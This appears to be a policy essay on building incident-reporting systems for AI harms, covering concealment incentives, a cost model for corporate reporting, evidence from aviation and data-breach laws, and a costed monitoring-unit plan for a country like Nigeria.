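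The case against monitoring is strongest where victims have no remedy, because a programme there would collect painful stories and offer nothing in return. People would have good reason to stop reporting. Monitoring should be built into services that already help victims, such as legal aid offices and abuse helplines. One interview can then both open a case and create a record, as the complaint against Svea Ekonomi did in Finland.

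### Why states and companies conceal incidents

Countries that report outbreaks openly can face travel and trade restrictions. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already in Europe. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its ability to detect new variants quickly. India faced similar restrictions in 1994, when several countries stopped flights and food imports after reports of plague in Surat.

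These cases show that reporting can harm the country that reports, but not how often the prospect of harm keeps governments silent. They also show the limits of promising leniency, since the WHO did not impose the restrictions and could not prevent them. Similarly, an AI regulator can promise not to fine a lender that reports a fault, but it cannot stop the lender's customers from leaving. It also cannot stop investors from comparing a country that finds 50 incidents unfavourably with a neighbour that has not looked for any.

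A company that cares only about money would report an incident when *R* is less than *qL*, where *R* is its loss from reporting, *L* is its loss if someone else exposes the incident, and *q* is the chance of exposure. If reporting costs $200,000 and exposure costs $1 million, the company would report only if the chance of exposure were above 20 per cent. If that chance were 5 per cent, exposure would have to cost more than $4 million for the company to report.

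Large fines therefore do little where nobody looks for incidents. Newspaper readers, helplines and paired tests can make a reporting law more effective by raising *q*, even if they find few incidents themselves. Waiving fines for prompt reports also helps, because it lowers *R*.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* presents evidence from American industries for both leniency towards those who report and mandatory reporting. Aviation workers have sent more than two million confidential reports to a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Regulators generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. NASA runs a similar programme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so confidentiality alone isn't enough. Laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average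 of 10.1 per cent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

India's proposed database removes the threat of penalties. This may encourage staff to report near misses, but a lender that knowingly discriminates has little reason to report it. A better rule would waive fines for late paperwork or honest mistakes when a company reports promptly, and heavily penalise deliberate concealment. The waiver should not remove a victim's right to compensation. Where the state is hiding an incident, neither fines nor leniency will help much, so people need a way to report to someone outside government.

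### A minimal arrangement for one country

The following plan for a country like Nigeria combines evidence on disease monitoring and AI monitoring. Nobody has tried it, and all of its numbers are guesses made for planning.

A university or legal aid organisation would host a small monitoring unit, and a written agreement would give the unit access to selected complaint records. The unit would sit outside the regulator, as in the aviation example. The regulator would name one official who could demand a company's records when the unit had good evidence.

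The unit would rely mainly on sources that already exist:

- Fraud, consumer and abuse helplines would add a question about suspected fake voices, fake images or automated decisions.
- Fact-checkers would send a monthly list of AI cases in which someone may have suffered harm.
- Part-time readers would go through a few local-language newspapers and radio transcripts each week.
- Anyone could report by phone or messaging app, in the main local languages.

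These sources would probably miss the Kano lender. The unit should therefore also run a paired test each year on one system that nobody has complained about, such as a popular loan app. Published audits are so rare in Africa that even one a year would be a significant addition.

The workload might look like this.

| Task | Cases a year | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of signals | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |
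| Basic checks | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Full investigations, including the paired test | 8 | 100 | 800 |

The 2,300 hours of work equal about one and a half full-time jobs, at 1,600 working hours per person. Two investigators, a coordinator and a half-time data manager should be enough to start, with a lawyer and an audio expert paid by the day. If helplines sent 6,000 signals instead of 600, triage alone would take nearly two people, so the unit should test its signal definitions in one state first.

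The unit would label each part of a claim as unverified, probable or confirmed, and a second investigator would label a fifth of the cases without seeing the first investigator's labels. The unit would keep confidential the names of people who report incidents.

Every three months, the unit would publish the number of cases under each label, the number of signals and the hours worked, so that readers could judge how thoroughly it had searched. It would send cases, without personal details, to the AIID, and warn monitors in neighbouring countries when a fault involved a product sold there. It would keep a coded list that researchers could compare with lists held by a bank or the police.

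Good measures of success would be the share of verified cases that AIM and the AIID did not already have, the time from harm to report, the share of cases from outside the largest cities, and the share of victims who received help. The number of incidents would be a poor measure because it rises when reporting improves. The unit should also record how many cases it could not settle because an operator withheld records, since that figure would support a request for stronger legal powers.

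The funders should agree in advance to close the unit if, after two years, it has verified fewer than ten incidents new to the global databases and the paired tests have found nothing. The helplines could keep their extra question at almost no cost, and the rest of the money could go to legal aid.
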